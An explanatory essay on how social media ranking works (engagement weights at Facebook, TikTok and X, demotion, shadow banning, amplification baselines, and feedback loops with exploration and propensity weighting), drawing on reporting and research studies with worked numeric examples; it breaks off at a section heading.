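Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction from five likes to zero as evidence of harm grew. *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) traces the change through the same documents. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Staff warned early on that this might favour controversial posts. Facebook cut the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, and in 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut the angry one to zero.

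According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not change. So for three years, Facebook had given extra points to a signal it could have removed without visibly reducing engagement. Data scientists could measure what the angry face was associated with, but only someone with authority over the ranking could decide to stop counting it.

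### TikTok's stated signals

TikTok has published less. *How TikTok Recommends Videos #ForYou* (2020) names three groups of signals. The first is what users do, such as liking or sharing videos, following accounts and posting comments. The second is information about the video, including its caption, sounds and hashtags. The third is device and account settings, such as language and country, which TikTok said received less weight. In the one comparison it gave, watching a longer video to the end is a stronger sign of interest than being in the same country as its creator. TikTok also said that an account's follower count is not a direct factor.

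That description gives no weights. An internal document that Ben Smith obtained for *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), in the New York Times, contained a simplified formula with the same structure as X's:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E is an expected amount, and V is the value TikTok places on the behaviour. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine and said it was written for non-technical employees. Watch time enters the score directly, along with likes and comments, but the document did not give the values of V.

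### Whether different weights would slow misinformation

Facebook's experience suggests that a company can improve a feed by changing a weight. Li and Gao argue that for misinformation on X, most of the problem comes from adding the predictions together, whatever the weights. They call the cause "engagement fungibility", meaning that enough likes can always make up for missing replies in a weighted sum. With the 2023 weights, a rise of 27 percentage points in the probability of a like offsets a fall of one point in the probability of a reply.

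The researchers class likes and retweets as fast reactions, because they take one click, and replies and quotes as slow ones, because the user has to write something. They labelled tweets as low- or high-credibility by the websites the tweets linked to, using a list of unreliable sites and a list of mainstream news outlets. This method labelled only 2.2% of the tweets. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes on an average low-credibility tweet, compared with 46.4% on a high-credibility one. If a relevance score simply adds up reactions, low-credibility tweets can make up for their smaller share of replies with one-click reactions.

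To test this, the researchers rebuilt the scoring stage of the 2023 system on a smaller scale. They trained a model to predict replies, retweets, likes and quotes, then applied Twitter's published weights and a weight of 2 that they chose for quotes. A simulator gave each tweet exposure in proportion to its score and generated reactions based on that exposure. They ran the simulation on 2,500 tweets of each kind, changing only the scoring rule.

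The rule that worked best in the simulation multiplies the whole score by a number between 0 and 1, which falls when the predicted slow engagement is below a threshold:

new score = old score × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(slow part − threshold) ÷ steepness))

Posts A and B show the effect. With the August weights, replies contribute 0.05 points to A and 0.10 to B. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the steepness is 0.02. B is exactly at the threshold, so it keeps half its score, or 0.055. A keeps about 8% of its score, or 0.011. B now ranks above A, although the weights have not changed.

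In the simulation, this gate reduced the share of exposure going to low-credibility tweets by 5% at the threshold used in the main test and by 8% at a stricter one. That exposure went to high-credibility tweets instead. The model also predicted more engagement for the tweets that gained exposure, so the researchers found no loss of engagement.

Changing the weights did less than the gate. Li and Gao tried 2,083 ways of dividing the weights among the four predictions. They measured the average exposure of low-credibility tweets minus that of high-credibility ones, and 74.3% of the divisions raised this difference. Setting the weights on likes and retweets to zero achieved 6.9% of the gate's effect. The best division achieved 74.6%, but it put all the weight on quotes, which would produce a very different feed.

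They also tested X's August 2026 weights for replies, quotes, retweets and likes. The difference in exposure changed by 0.8 (standard error 0.71), which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The order of the tweets hardly changed either, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old and new rankings. Pairs like A and B, which swap places, must therefore be unusual in this data, presumably because tweets with many likes tend to get many replies too.

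The simulation supports the claim that a sum gives low-credibility sources more exposure than a rule that requires replies would. This is narrower than the paper's title, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, implies. On X itself, the low-credibility tweets in the sample received on average only about a third as many impressions as the high-credibility ones, so requiring replies would increase a lead that mainstream sources already had.

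The gate also does little about individual false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the gate moved the tweets it rated misleading down slightly less than the others. The result was similar for tweets with Community Notes, the fact-checking notes written by X's users. X predicts what one particular person will do, but none of the 18 inputs to Li and Gao's model describes the viewer. A change in weights could therefore reorder individual feeds more than it reordered the simulated ranking.

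A more basic objection is that a reply may not be a sign of thought. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry), and that X had known angry replies were leading people to see more of it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quoted the remark, which responded to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026). If Bier is right, a gate that requires predicted replies could let through many of the posts that X was trying to show less often. Li and Gao's data offer only weak evidence against this, because tweets with angry or disgusted language drew only very slightly more of their engagement from retweets.

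X's remedy was the extra reply weight for people who follow each other, on the assumption that replies between friends are less often hostile. Bier called it a "15x boost", but the code adds 15 to the weight, which makes it four times as large. Bier also said that ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude. Engadget's reporter had not noticed this in their own feed, and neither gave data. By December, according to Mick, X had added labels for posts written mainly to get replies, with a note in the code that predicted replies to such posts do not count towards their ranking. The final switch for this rule is not in the public code, so outsiders cannot tell whether X has turned it on.

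## How platforms lower or raise a post's reach without removing it

X can label posts written mainly to get replies and rank them lower. Lowering a post's visibility without removing it is called demotion. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes several ways to do this. A platform can keep a post out of the candidates, so that no user will come across it however far they scroll. It can also let the post compete with a lower score, or apply either measure only to some users, such as those below a certain age.

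### Rules on what may be recommended

TikTok relies heavily on keeping posts out of its For You feed. Its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) lists 15 kinds of content that the company may exclude, including content related to misinformation, gambling and hate speech, unoriginal videos, and livestreams that mainly send viewers to other sites. TikTok also excludes everything made by users under 16, and it may make some ineligible content harder to find in search. People spend most of their TikTok time in For You, so an ineligible video misses most of the viewing on the app.

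Automated systems check each video against these standards before it appears. TikTok may also send videos with many views to human moderators, so a video can lose its eligibility after becoming popular.

Some of the standards cover material that many people would consider harmless. Tubefilter's *TikTok is cleaning up the For You Page* (2024) reported that the company was excluding videos about dieting and extreme fitness, and videos that shared sad quotes. The standards used to be in one list, but according to BusinessGhana's *TikTok’s new guidelines add subtle changes*, TikTok has since spread them across many sections of its guidelines. Creators can look up why a video is ineligible and appeal, but only in the app's Analytics menu, which they have to turn on first.

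### Cutting the score

Facebook more often leaves a post eligible to be shown but ranks it lower. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, says that a reduction may depend on how often the author has broken the rules and how confident the system is in its prediction. Meta does not publish the size of any reduction. It also personalises how it treats "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking a rule. For example, it makes a sexually suggestive photo less visible to people who prefer not to see them.

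Meta's published list of demotions had 28 categories when Facebook first released it in September 2021, as Tobitt (2021) reported in *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion*. The change log of Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* shows that the company dropped the category for news articles without bylines in March 2022 and removed fourteen others in July 2025, including those for sensationalist health content and "suspicious virality". Adding up all the changes leaves about four categories.

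Meta may still demote some of the content it took off the list. It removed the general guideline on borderline content in October 2023 because it had moved to personalised ranking for such posts. Meta gave no reason in the log for removing thirteen of the fourteen guidelines it dropped in July 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether those reductions ended or continued in another form.

In January 2025, Meta told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025). Meta had been demoting posts with the help of a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. The classifier estimated how likely a fact-checker was to rate a post false, using signs such as comments from readers who didn't believe it. Meta's own analyses had found that such classifiers could reduce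 the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%, though Platformer did not explain how Meta had measured this. Joel Kaplan, a Meta executive, wrote that the company demoted too much content based on predictions that it might break the rules. Acting on predictions does demote some posts that broke no rule, but Meta did not publish an error rate to compare with the 90% reduction.

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. Outside evaluators assess a sample of videos, and YouTube trains models on their consensus to find similar ones. The company reported that the time US viewers spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70% in 2019. YouTube extended the changes to all its markets by March 2021 and set a goal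 of keeping views of this kind below 0.5%, presumably of all views from such recommendations.

Outsiders can hardly check the 70% figure. Gillespie points out that YouTube defines borderline content through its own efforts to identify it. If the classifier misses a conspiracy video, YouTube may keep recommending the video without counting it as borderline.

Platforms sometimes reduce a post's reach without judging the post to be bad. X, for example, lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author to keep a feed varied. If an author has three posts with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the system halves the second score and quarters the third, the scores become 1.0, 0.45 and 0.2. The third post may then disappear from the feed, although it would have kept its full score if the author had posted nothing else.

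### Why halving a score does not halve reach

A feed depends on the order of the scores, so the effect of a cut depends on the competition. Suppose a user looks at five posts and the system has six candidates:

| Post | Original score and place | After halving A | After halving B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, first | 20, first | 40, first |
| B | 10, second | 10, second | 5, sixth |
| C | 9, third | 9, third | 9, second |
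| D | 8, fourth | 8, fourth | 8, third |
| E | 7, fifth | 7, fifth | 7, fourth |
| F | 6, sixth | 6, sixth | 6, fifth |

Halving a post's score doesn't affect its rank if no competing post has more than half of its original score. The same cut can push another post out of view in one user's feed but not in another's, because users have different candidate posts. If 1,000 people would have seen a post and the cut pushes it out of view for 600 of them, its immediate reach falls by 60%. Depending on the competing posts' scores, the loss could be anything from nothing to 100%.

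Facebook demoted harmful posts by halving their scores, Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. This moved most of them far down the feed, but in 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts reached a billion. A post with a billion points stayed at the top after its score was halved, and it would have taken more than 20 halvings to bring it down to an ordinary score. One employee wrote that it was a "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

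The cut therefore failed on posts with extremely high predicted engagement, which were probably among those Facebook most needed to slow down. Excluding a post from the candidates works whatever its score. But a mistaken exclusion has its full effect even if some users would find the post very relevant, whereas a mistaken cut may do such a post little harm.

### Attention falls with position

A demoted post may lose attention even if it stays on the screen. People tend to choose items near the top of a list partly because of the items' position, an effect researchers call position bias. This effect is hard to measure on a live feed because the system puts the posts it predicts people will like at the top.

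Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, separated the two effects by showing the same posts in different places. They took screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's feed of popular posts, with ten posts in each, and rotated the order so that every post could appear at every rank. They asked 585 American Reddit users to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about, and repeated this with two more sets of posts.

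A post in the lower half of the list had about 40% lower odds of selection than the same post at the top. Odds are the chance of selection divided by the chance of no selection, so selections themselves fell by slightly less. In the raw counts, participants selected the top post 628 times and posts in places six to ten an average of 411 times each, about 35% fewer. Interest in a post's topic raised the odds by about 40%, not quite enough to offset a move from the top to the lower half.

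Participants were more likely to choose the top post but seemed largely unaware that its position influenced them. Only 4.6% named position as a reason for their choices, while 94% named the content. Rank made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found the posts.

The effect is probably larger on a real feed. Participants had two minutes to look at a still image of ten posts, whereas someone scrolling a real feed may stop after three posts. Chan and colleagues did not test an endless feed or one that fills the screen with a single video, so their 40% figure should not be applied directly to TikTok.

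### Deliberate boosts

Platforms also raise the reach of some posts on purpose. In search results and recommendations for news and topics that attract misinformation, YouTube favours sources it considers authoritative. It also shows those sources prominently in separate rows for breaking news and top news.

Users look at a limited number of posts, so boosting some makes others less visible. X, for example, multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. If it instead multiplied the scores of posts from followed accounts by 1.33, posts with positive scores would appear in the same order, even though the company could call the first rule a demotion and the second a boost.

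Since October 1, 2026, YouTube's Shorts feed has favoured original videos and reduced the reach of videos that people re-upload without changes of their own, according to AIR Media-Tech's *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates* (2026), a guide from a company that works with YouTube creators.

### Whether reduction is content moderation

Gillespie argues that reducing a post's reach is a form of content moderation, although public arguments about moderation mostly concern deleted posts and banned accounts. Companies reduce the reach of the same kinds of content they remove, such as misinformation and conspiracy theories, and often use the same tools. Facebook, for example, seems to use one set of classifiers for both, and may remove a post that scores very high but demote one that scores slightly lower. With either measure, a company may misjudge a post or treat one group of users worse than another.

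Safety teams usually handle removal, while recommendation teams try to increase engagement and satisfaction. Gillespie thinks this division has helped demotion escape scrutiny. He based this partly on background conversations with a dozen or more employees of five large platforms, some of whom gave him reasons for demoting posts that the companies do not advertise. Demoting a post causes less political trouble than removing it, and the company may still earn money from people who seek it out. Demotion also lets a company act quickly against new kinds of content before it can write a precise rule.

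In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg publicly defended reducing the reach of borderline posts. He argued that engagement rises as content approaches the limit of what is allowed, wherever Facebook draws that limit. Banning borderline posts would therefore only move the limit and recreate the problem, so he said Facebook should make them less rewarding instead. Gillespie is not convinced by this theory of human taste. He notes that it makes Facebook look like a bystander and that Zuckerberg's graphs only look mathematical.

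The companies' other defence is that nobody is owed an audience. TikTok warns in its Community Guidelines, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, that "not all content is guaranteed to be recommended". YouTube stressed that its 2019 change affected recommendations, not whether a video was available. Platformer says such measures restrict "freedom of reach", a phrase from the technologist Aza Raskin, as distinct from freedom of expression.

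This defence is right that every ranking puts some posts last and that no author can reasonably demand first place. But an author can still have a fair complaint if a platform demotes a post for a bad or secret reason, just as a job applicant with no right to the job can if an employer rejects them for such a reason. Gillespie's argument is strongest where a company singles out content that it considers harmful. He also counts broader choices as moderation, such as showing less political content or favouring posts from friends over news. If those choices count, almost any ranking decision could, and the word "moderation" would no longer distinguish a penalty for a hoax from an ordinary preference for one kind of post.

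Gillespie wrote in 2022 that companies left reductions in posts' reach out of their transparency reports. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since required platforms to explain many demotions to the people affected. *Beyond Removal* (2025) used the law's public database to study how platforms reduce visibility.

### Shadow banning

Shadow banning means limiting the visibility of someone's posts without telling them, while their account appears to work normally. In an older, narrower sense, it meant that only the author could see the posts. A company that secretly demotes posts can therefore truthfully deny shadow banning in the narrow sense. Gillespie worries that the term helps companies avoid criticism, which is one reason he prefers "reduction".

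Users can test some claims of shadow banning. Someone who thinks her posts no longer appear in search can ask several people to look for them from different accounts. A TikTok creator can check the Analytics menu for a notice that a video is ineligible. If a platform offers a chronological feed, followers can check whether a post is missing from it.

A claim such as "this post would have reached 50,000 people instead of 5,000" is much harder to test. Unlike a deleted post, a demoted one stays up, with fewer views than its author hoped for. The cause might be a demotion, dull content, or a big news story that broke an hour later. Early viewers also affect who sees the post next, so a small difference at the start can grow. Gillespie concludes that there is no "normal" reach to measure the loss against. Claims about motive, for example that a company demoted someone because of their politics,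 need still more evidence, such as internal records or a comparison of many similar accounts.

A company could still measure the average effect of a demotion rule by exempting some posts at random and comparing their reach with that of the others. This would not reveal how many views any one author had lost, but it could show whether the rule affects one group more than another. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't control the ranking. Gillespie finds it disheartening that the best evidence about these practices still comes from surveys of users who suspect they have been shadow banned.

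### Amplification compared with what

To say that an algorithm "amplified" or suppressed a post, we need a baseline to compare it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform shows 1 million posts in a day, and they average 2,000 impressions and 40 likes each. A person with 250 followers posts a joke, and a classifier wrongly marks it as borderline. The platform demotes the joke, which then gets 1,000 impressions and 10 likes.

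| Baseline | Impressions the joke would get | Actual impressions compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, if half the followers see the joke | 125 | 8 times as many |
| Random selection, with an equal share for every post | 2,000 | Half as many |
| Popularity, with impressions in proportion to likes | 500 | Twice as many |
| The same ranking without the demotion | 4,000 | A quarter as many |

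The author can correctly complain that the platform cut the joke's reach by 75%, and the company can answer, also correctly, that its algorithm showed the joke to far more people than a chronological feed would have.

None of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favours people who post often. Random selection would fill feeds with posts in languages the user cannot read. Popularity depends on likes, which a post can get only after the platform has shown it to people. The most useful baseline for judging a particular demotion is the same ranking without it, but this takes the rest of the ranking as given, so it can't show whether that ranking favours certain posts.

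Stray, Halevy and colleagues concluded in their review *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022; final version 2024) that amplification is not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems. They found that many definitions in effect count an item as amplified if the platform showed it at all. They accepted the term as reasonable when user sharing and system recommendations together give a post a huge audience in a short time. Even then, it is difficult to say how much of that audience came from the algorithm.

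Several of the reviewers work at technology companies, which have an interest in resisting rules against amplification, but the table supports their point. Researchers can still measure amplification if they name a baseline. Studies of political content usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. A law that forbids platforms to "amplify" harmful posts would need to name a baseline too. Otherwise, a company could cut a post's reach by three quarters by demoting it and still break the law because more people saw it than would have in a chronological feed.

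## How a system that learns from its own recommendations goes wrong

When a platform demotes a post or otherwise ranks it low, it collects fewer reactions to that post, and the next version of the ranking model learns from those reactions. The ranking model for the YouTube Music homepage, for instance, trains continuously on the last four weeks of impressions and the reactions to them, according to *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026).

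A system that learns from its own recommendations creates a feedback loop. It shows some items, records what people do with them, adjusts its model to fit those records, and uses the new model to decide what to show next. If nobody sees an item, the system gets no evidence for or against it. The data therefore suffer from selection bias, because they only cover how people reacted to items that earlier models chose, and people may have reacted differently to the rest. Such biases can intensify each time the loop repeats, according to the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020).

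### Two equally good posts

Suppose posts A and B both have a true click rate of 10%. After ten impressions each, A has two clicks and B has none. This is unsurprising, since a post with a 10% click rate gets no clicks in its first ten impressions about 35% of the time.

The system now estimates a click rate of 20% for A and 0% for B. If it always shows the post with the higher estimate, A gets every later impression. A's estimate falls towards 10%, but it can never reach zero because A already has two clicks. B is never shown again, so its estimate stays at zero. The system never learns that the two posts are equal. A test of its predictions would not reveal the mistake, because its prediction for the only post it shows soon becomes accurate.

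The same rule can drop a better post. If B's true click rate were 20%, it would still have an 11% chance of getting no clicks in its first ten impressions.

Now suppose the system reserves a tenth of its impressions for a random choice between A and B. The table gives the average result if A keeps all the other impressions:

| Further impressions | A: clicks ÷ impressions | A's estimate | B: clicks ÷ impressions | B's estimate |
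|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% | 0 ÷ 10 | 0% |
| 200 | 21 ÷ 200 | 10.5% | 1 ÷ 20 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 97 ÷ 960 | 10.1% | 5 ÷ 60 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 952 ÷ 9,510 | 10.0% | 50 ÷ 510 | 9.8% |

B will often catch up sooner because a few lucky clicks can lift its estimate above A's. The system then gives B the other nine-tenths of the impressions until the lead changes again.

The random impressions don't reduce clicks here because the posts are equally good. If B's true click rate were 2%, the system would give 50 of every 1,000 impressions to a worse post and get 96 clicks on average instead of 100.

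Real systems rarely rely on raw counts alone. When Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, chooses which new posts to try out, it combines the counts with a prediction based on the post's content and source, according to Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*:

estimate = (α × N + engagements) ÷ (N + impressions)

Here α is the predicted engagement rate and N sets how much weight the prediction gets. If α is 10% and N is 20, the estimates after ten impressions are 13.3% for A and 6.7% for B. The gap is much smaller, but a system that always picks the higher estimate would still usually drop B, because A's estimate settles near 10%, which is above B's 6.7%.

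### A music market with eight histories

People can create a similar loop without any trained model. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the participants were recruited from a site for teenagers. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

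The researchers randomly divided the people who saw download counts among eight "worlds". Each world started with no downloads and counted only its own, so the same songs had eight separate chances to succeed. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random order. In the second, the people who saw the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. A song's share of the downloads also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

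A real platform has only one history. A model trained on downloads from one of these worlds would treat a song's early luck as evidence of its appeal, and nothing in that world's data could correct the mistake. The second experiment resembles a ranked feed more closely, but it combined the ordering with visible counts, so it can't show how large the effect of position bias alone would be in a feed that hides its counts.

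A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers showed some of 12,207 participants an inverted ranking, in which unpopular songs appeared popular and popular ones unpopular. Over time, the false popularity or unpopularity of most songs became real, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole. Quality therefore limits the loop's effect. A popularity loop also isn't always harmful, because it can bring a good item to more people, as the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes.

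### What happens when simulated systems retrain

Outsiders can't rerun a platform's history, so researchers have mostly studied repeated retraining in simulations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. In every round, each user picked one new item based on her own preferences and its rank in her recommendations. With the settings they used, a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to her more than six times as much.

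The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an ideal one given each user's true preferences. They measured how similar two users' histories were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two users each chose ten items and had five in common, their similarity would be 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference later disappeared. When they retrained after every round, the four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the extra similarity did not make users like their choices any more. Users who lost the most compared with the ideal recommender generally became the most similar to their nearest neighbour. Users' tastes were fixed, so only the recommendations could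 have caused this. The size of the effect depends on assumptions such as the steep advantage of the item ranked first.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, adding simulated choices to the users' profiles each time. The recommendations shifted towards more popular films on average and, across all users, covered a shrinking share of the catalogue.

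Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, their recorded preferences moved further from their starting point than men's did, and towards those of the whole, mostly male, population. The researchers stress that the system's record of women's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The simulation probably overstates the loop's effect, because users' profiles grew only through recommended films, whereas real people also hear about films from friends. The paper's mathematical proof that popularity keeps rising has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the recommendations are always more popular than the data behind them.

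In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a loop that also changes the user. In their basic example, she becomes more interested in an item when she clicks on it and less interested when she sees it without clicking. They call her interest "degenerate" if it moves without limit away from where it began. They prove that this happens under mild conditions if the system never stops showing the item. Roughly, the conditions are that a strong interest always has some chance of growing and a weak one some chance of shrinking.

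They then simulated a recommender that showed a user five of 100 items at a time. Every version except random selection quickly narrowed to the same five items. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them, so better predictions made the problem worse. Adding a little noise to the exact recommender sped up the drift further, because it helped the recommender find the items whose appeal grew fastest. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items stopped the drift for some recommenders, but not for the exact one. These results depend on an assumption about how interest changes, which the researchers did not test on real users.

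A newer simulation suggests that feedback loops don't always make people more alike. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm. They retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years and varied how often users followed the recommendations. With the Amazon data, three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases when users always followed recommendations, compared with when they never did. With the Last.fm data, the overlap in listening grew by at most 15%, and one simple recommender slightly reduced it.

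They also found that each person's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender, and they attribute this to the feedback loop. However, the same decline occurred at every rate of following recommendations they tested, including zero. So at least part of the decline must come from the simulation's model of people's own choices, which draws 40% of their options from the things they already consume most. At the end of the two years, simulated Last.fm users who followed more recommendations had more varied habits than those who followed fewer.

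### Evidence from live systems

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms tested what happens when a system briefly shows something it would normally leave out. In 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. It raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each user had been shown one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

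The reminders reached 18.5% of the treated group and 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and the difference was still 3.6% eight weeks after the boost ended. The treated group's feeds also changed. For example, games made up 3.92% of the control group's feed, and their share of the treated group's feed was about 4% larger than that throughout the following weeks.

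The researchers argue that the system had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The reminder supplied the missing evidence, and the system updated its recommendations. Random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of the feed rose by only 0.58%, from 2.03% to about 2.04%. The researchers respond that related categories, such as games and anime, grew most. Even so, people who had started staying up later may have given the system different data for reasons unrelated to celebrities.

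At YouTube Music, the feedback loop undid a correction meant to favor new releases. Ranganathan and colleagues boosted recently released songs and albums by multiplying their scores, without changing the model. New releases got many more impressions in the first days, but listeners did not click on enough of them. Other parts of the ranking system demoted items with many unclicked impressions, and the model learned from the same data. Impressions returned to normal within a few days, so a one-day test would have made the boost look successful. Over two weeks, it had no significant effect on engagement with new releases.

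### Exploration and its costs

Exploration means showing items partly to find out how people react to them. The random tenth in the example of A and B is the simplest kind. X's boost for posts with fewer than 1,000 impressions does something similar. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that divides billions of exploratory impressions among millions of new items.

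A more selective method adds a bonus to items about which the system has little data. Suppose the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of impressions. After ten impressions each, A scores 20% + 32% = 52% and B scores 0% + 32% = 32%, so the system shows A. By the time A has five clicks from 40 impressions, its score has fallen to 12.5% + 16% = 28.5%, below B's 32%, so the system shows B again. Unlike random selection, this method uses few impressions on items about which the system already has plenty of data.

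Exploration often reduces engagement in the short term, and ordinary experiments miss much of its benefit because when users in the test group help the system discover a good video, users in the control group can see it too. For *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), Su, Wang and colleagues therefore divided both the users and the videos of a large short-video platform into two groups. In one group, the system reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group than in the other passed 10,000 positive interactions, and the increase was similar at 1 million and 10 million. The count included only interactions after a video had left the reserved places and was competing normally.

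The researchers then tested whether users benefit from a larger stock of successful videos by hiding a random part of the stock from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This supports exploration only indirectly, because removing videos at random is not the reverse of discovering new ones.

Pinterest reports a similar long-term gain. Its changes since 2024 contributed to a 350% increase in impressions of new content, and Gudmundsson and colleagues found that better user retention outweighed the short-term loss. They compared a group that saw no content newer than the start of the experiment with normal users, who had an equal amount of content removed at random. That comparison measures the value of new content and exploration together, and people would probably tire of a feed with nothing new however the platform chose the posts.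 To limit the short-term loss, Pinterest stops testing a post once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate is low.

Random exploration can also produce no visible benefit. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that the shopping app Taobao added randomly chosen unfamiliar items to its feed and found no significant increase in discovery. Its engineers had more success adding unfamiliar items that the model scored highly but that had not made it into the feed. This method sacrifices less than random exploration, but it wouldn't have helped post B, whose score was low because of missing evidence.

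At YouTube Music, a ranking bonus for items the model was uncertain about raised engagement with day-old releases by 7.75%. It did not significantly change overall homepage engagement, though the range of artists narrowed slightly. But engagement with those releases still rose by 5.32% when engineers trained the model to estimate its uncertainty and did not use the estimates in ranking. The engineers could not fully explain this second increase. Much of the apparent benefit of exploration may have come from a side effect of training.

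### Inverse propensity weighting

Another remedy leaves the feed alone and corrects the data. A click is stronger evidence of interest if few people were likely to see the item. Inverse propensity weighting therefore counts each click as

weight = 1 ÷ probability that the user saw the item

That probability is the "propensity". A click in a slot that only 20% of people look at has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2, so it counts five times. Two posts with 1,000 impressions each show the effect:

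| Post | People who look at its slot | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| D | 20% | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The raw clicks make C look four times as good as D. Weighting makes them equal, which is correct because 10% of the people who looked at each post clicked on it. The same method can correct for how likely the system was to show an item.

The correction is only as accurate as the propensities, which engineers usually have to estimate. Large weights also magnify chance. If 1% of people look at a slot, one accidental click there counts as 100 clicks. Engineers can cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap brings back some of the bias. In a brief trial in their simulation, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting made users less alike and increased how much they liked their choices. The YouTube Music engineers never ran a weighted version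 on the live service because the versions they tried made training unstable, even with capped weights.

Weighting cannot recover items that the system does not show. Once the system has dropped post B, the probability of showing it is zero, so its weight, 1 ÷ 0, is undefined. B also gets no new clicks to weight, and its first ten impressions produced zero clicks, which stay zero under any weight. If the system chooses at random for a tenth of its impressions, B has at least a 5% chance of getting each impression. A click on B then counts up to 20 times, so weighting works once the system has done some exploration.

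Recommenders also lack evidence about new songs. The YouTube Music engineers tried a different correction, which estimates the effect of an item's position during training and ignores that effect when ranking. Engagement with music that was new to the listener rose by 4.70%, but engagement with songs and albums released in the past week fell by 3.39%. The correction removed an unfair advantage of popular items, including new releases by popular artists, but it could not supply the missing evidence about new songs.

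Exploring by choosing randomly among the candidates cannot help a post that retrieval has left out. Pinterest's engineers traced where new posts dropped out and found that in search the main obstacle was retrieval, even though relevant new posts were available. In recommendations of posts related to the one a user was viewing, new posts got through retrieval, but the ranking model placed most of them too low to appear. The engineers therefore had to change both stages.

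## How users and creators change in response to ranking

A feed can change what users want to watch and what creators decide to make, and the new behaviour then enters the training data. Exploration and weighting improve that data, but they do not account for these changes.

The best-known concern about users is the "rabbit hole", a feed that narrows towards one theme because the system recommends more of the same after each view. For example, someone watches a video claiming that the earth is flat, the system recommends three similar ones, she watches two of them, and after a few days her feed shows little else.

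### Did the system narrow the feed, or did the user?

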